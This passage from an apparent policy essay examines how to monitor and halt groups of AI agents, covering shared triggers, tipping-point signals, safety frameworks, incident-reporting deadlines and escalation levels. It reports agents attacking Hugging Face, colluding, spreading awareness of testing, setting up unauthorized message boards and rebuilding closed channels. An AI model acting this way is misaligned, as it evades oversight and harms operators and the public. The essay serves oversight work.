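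Test recognition may be a bigger problem in groups, because one agent that notices it is being tested could tell the rest. An assessor can search the agents' messages for mentions of testing and compare groups that discussed being tested with groups that did not. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internals, since tests of behavior alone are increasingly affected by models' ability to distinguish testing from real use.

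### Sudden change in many instances

An average rate of misbehavior can hide the risk that many agents will misbehave at once. Suppose that 10,000 agents each misbehave on 0.1% of days. If they do so independently, about 10 misbehave on a typical day, and the operator can deal with them one at a time. If they all react to the same trigger, all 10,000 misbehave on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on it won't distinguish between them.

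Anderson thinks developers and outside evaluators underestimate this risk. Some safety arguments rely on evidence that current models don't pursue a hidden goal in every situation. Those arguments would fail if agents that normally behave well adopted a bad goal only in response to something in a shared environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations: models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and misalignment that appears only in some contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anderson finds the report's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable but expects many of its arguments to weaken as models become more capable.

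No quarterly test would warn of such a change, so the response has to be automatic. An operator could limit how many agents may use one login at once, or halt a group when an unusually large share of its members try the same forbidden action within a few minutes. It could also give every new instruction, tool or shared document to 1% of the agents first. If those agents misbehaved, the other 99% would not yet have been exposed to the trigger. This precaution fails when the trigger, such as a news report, reaches all the agents from outside.

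### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs that a system is about to change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes the theory that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Their fluctuations also grow larger, and each measurement becomes more like the one before. In one experiment, researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake and saw such signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

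The model that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia fitted to groups of AI agents implies the same slowing. In their model, agents stay evenly split between two options while the majority force $\beta$ is below 1. After a small disturbance, the time the group takes to return most of the way to an even split is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

The group's recovery time is 2 turns per agent when $\beta$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A monitor could therefore disturb the group slightly at regular intervals and check whether it takes longer each time to recover.

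No published experiment seems to have shown these signs giving advance warning of a change in a group of AI agents. The signs may also fail outside the laboratory. Slowing appears when conditions shift gradually, but a new model version or a shared trigger changes a group in one step. A small group can also tip by chance before it gets close to the point where tipping is inevitable. Many of the more capable models in the experiments already had a majority force above 1, so a group of them would be past that tipping point from the start.

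The idea would be easy to test. Researchers could start with a group that agrees on one option, slowly add agents that always choose the other, and check whether recovery slows before the group switches. They would also need to count how often the signs appear in groups that never switch. Until somebody does this, an operator could record the signs but shouldn't rely on them to decide when to act.

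### Thresholds in company policies and the EU code

The main safety frameworks set their thresholds by what a model or AI system can do, and rarely mention groups of agents. Of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. None is defined for a group. But Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which in practice would require many instances working together.

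The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has since added safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defined "critical capability levels" for models. A test of one model can miss what a thousand copies would do together, so each framework needs at least a rule for how many agents to include in its tests.

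The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering groups. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models, not AI systems, but it directs providers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the architecture and other software that a model may become part of. An appendix lists "colluding" with other AI systems, as well as conflict and poor coordination with them, among the tendencies that can create risk. Providers must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. However, the code sets no measured level for a group, and companies can choose other ways of complying with the law.

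A threshold is useful only if crossing it has consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

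In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, though this judgment was somewhat uncertain. The two statements are compatible. Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to gain lead time, but it gives the company making the forecast a lot of discretion. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

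### Duties to report incidents

Several laws now require developers to tell a government when something goes wrong. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main state deadlines, and the law firm BCLP lists the EU deadlines.

| Place | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
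| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

In New York and California, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns of it. This limits the reports' value as warnings, because a developer may not notice an incident quickly. OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. California also defines incidents narrowly. Its definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. A message board that agents set up without permission might not qualify until they used it to do something much worse.

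Near misses would make better warnings than disasters, since they come earlier and there are more of them. METR, whose staff investigated the attack, wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether instances colluded, among other questions. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

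### Who would see a group that spans several companies

Outside evaluators now have more access than they did a year ago. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

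Each company arranges this access separately. If 500 agents at one firm coordinated with 500 at another, each firm's monitor would see only half of the group, and the coordination might appear only as messages to an unknown outside service. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be best placed to notice a connection, but confidentiality could prevent its staff from combining what they learn. METR has shown that companies will share some information with a trusted outsider. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 drew on data from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But the report reviewed past events, and detecting a group while it is active would require current records.

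Governments could fill part of the gap. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Its AI Office also receives serious-incident reports from different companies and could compare them. But the Office would still learn of a group of AI systems only after somebody had noticed one of those systems.

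A clearing house for warning signs could work sooner. Companies could send it technical traces of suspicious coordination, such as the addresses of unauthorized message boards and the public keys that agents use to sign messages. It could look for matches between companies' reports without seeing customers' data. Cloud providers and companies that host code would have to take part too, because agents from different developers are more likely to meet on their services than inside any one developer's systems.

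### Who should act at each level of alarm

The decision to stop a group depends on both the chance that the alarm is real and the cost of stopping. If stopping costs $C$ and letting a dangerous group continue would cost $H$, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above $C/H$. Suppose a one-day stop costs $20,000 and a dangerous group would do $1 million of damage. The break-even chance is 2%, so an alarm with a 15% chance of being real justifies stopping. If the group runs an important service and the stop would cost $500,000, the break-even chance is 50%. The operator should then wait for the second test, if that test takes hours rather than weeks.

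This calculation does not work for the most serious risks. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, a one-in-50-million chance of it would justify a $20,000 stop, and an operator that followed the rule literally would never run any agents. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. A more practical approach is to start with low-cost steps and reserve a full stop for stronger evidence, as in this possible scheme.

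| Level | Evidence | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One monitor flags a group | Staff on duty | Save the records and run a different kind of test the same day |
| 2 | The second test agrees, or the group's ability reaches the warning threshold | A named safety officer | Block new instances, close unneeded channels, withdraw shared logins and inform an outside evaluator |
| 3 | Agents exceed their permissions together, or rebuild a channel that staff closed | Staff on duty, without further approval | Stop the whole group at once, then tell the regulator and any firms affected |
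| 4 | The group spans several firms or runs an essential service | A public body, together with the firms | Halt every part of the group at an agreed time and start the substitutes |

At the third level, the staff on duty need the authority to act because a swarm can do a great deal while they look for a manager. Company policies were not written for decisions this fast. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about each risk report. That process suits a decision about a new model but would be too slow during an attack. Someone other than the project's manager should decide when the agents can restart, since the manager will usually have a deadline to meet.

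False alarms also do harm that the formula doesn't include. Staff who stop ten harmless groups in a row may hesitate to stop the eleventh, and customers may demand an exemption. An operator can reduce this harm by publishing how many alarms turned out to be real and by never penalizing staff for a reasonable stop. Making agents easy to pause and resume would help even more, because it lowers $C$ for every alarm.

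### Limits on the size of swarms

A government or a company could also limit how many agents work together. The strongest reason is that groups can change their behavior as they grow, as they did in Flint and colleagues' word-matching game. A limit keeps a group within the range that an assessor has tested, prevents an operator from suddenly adding many more agents, and leaves people fewer agents to stop if something goes wrong.

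A limit on the number of agents is hard to set because the group size at which behavior changed in that game varied enormously with the model and the words. A limit low enough to be safe in every case would rule out valuable work, such as the 10,000-agent effort that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. An operator might also get around the limit by using fewer, faster agents or by splitting one group into ten that exchange results.

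A limit on the size of official groups can miss the groups that matter most. Each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was officially a group of one, so any limit would have permitted them. A limit also would not prevent thousands of separate copies from reacting to the same trigger.

For these reasons, a single legal maximum on group size would be hard to justify on present evidence. A better rule would let an operator run a group at most twice as large as the largest it had tested with the same model and tools. The operator would also need limits on shared logins, total computing budget and connections to outside services, which are easier to enforce than a cap on group size and apply even to agents that nobody meant to work together. This would hardly affect small groups doing ordinary office work, but it would slow firms that want to expand quickly and give some advantage to rivals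 in countries without the rule.
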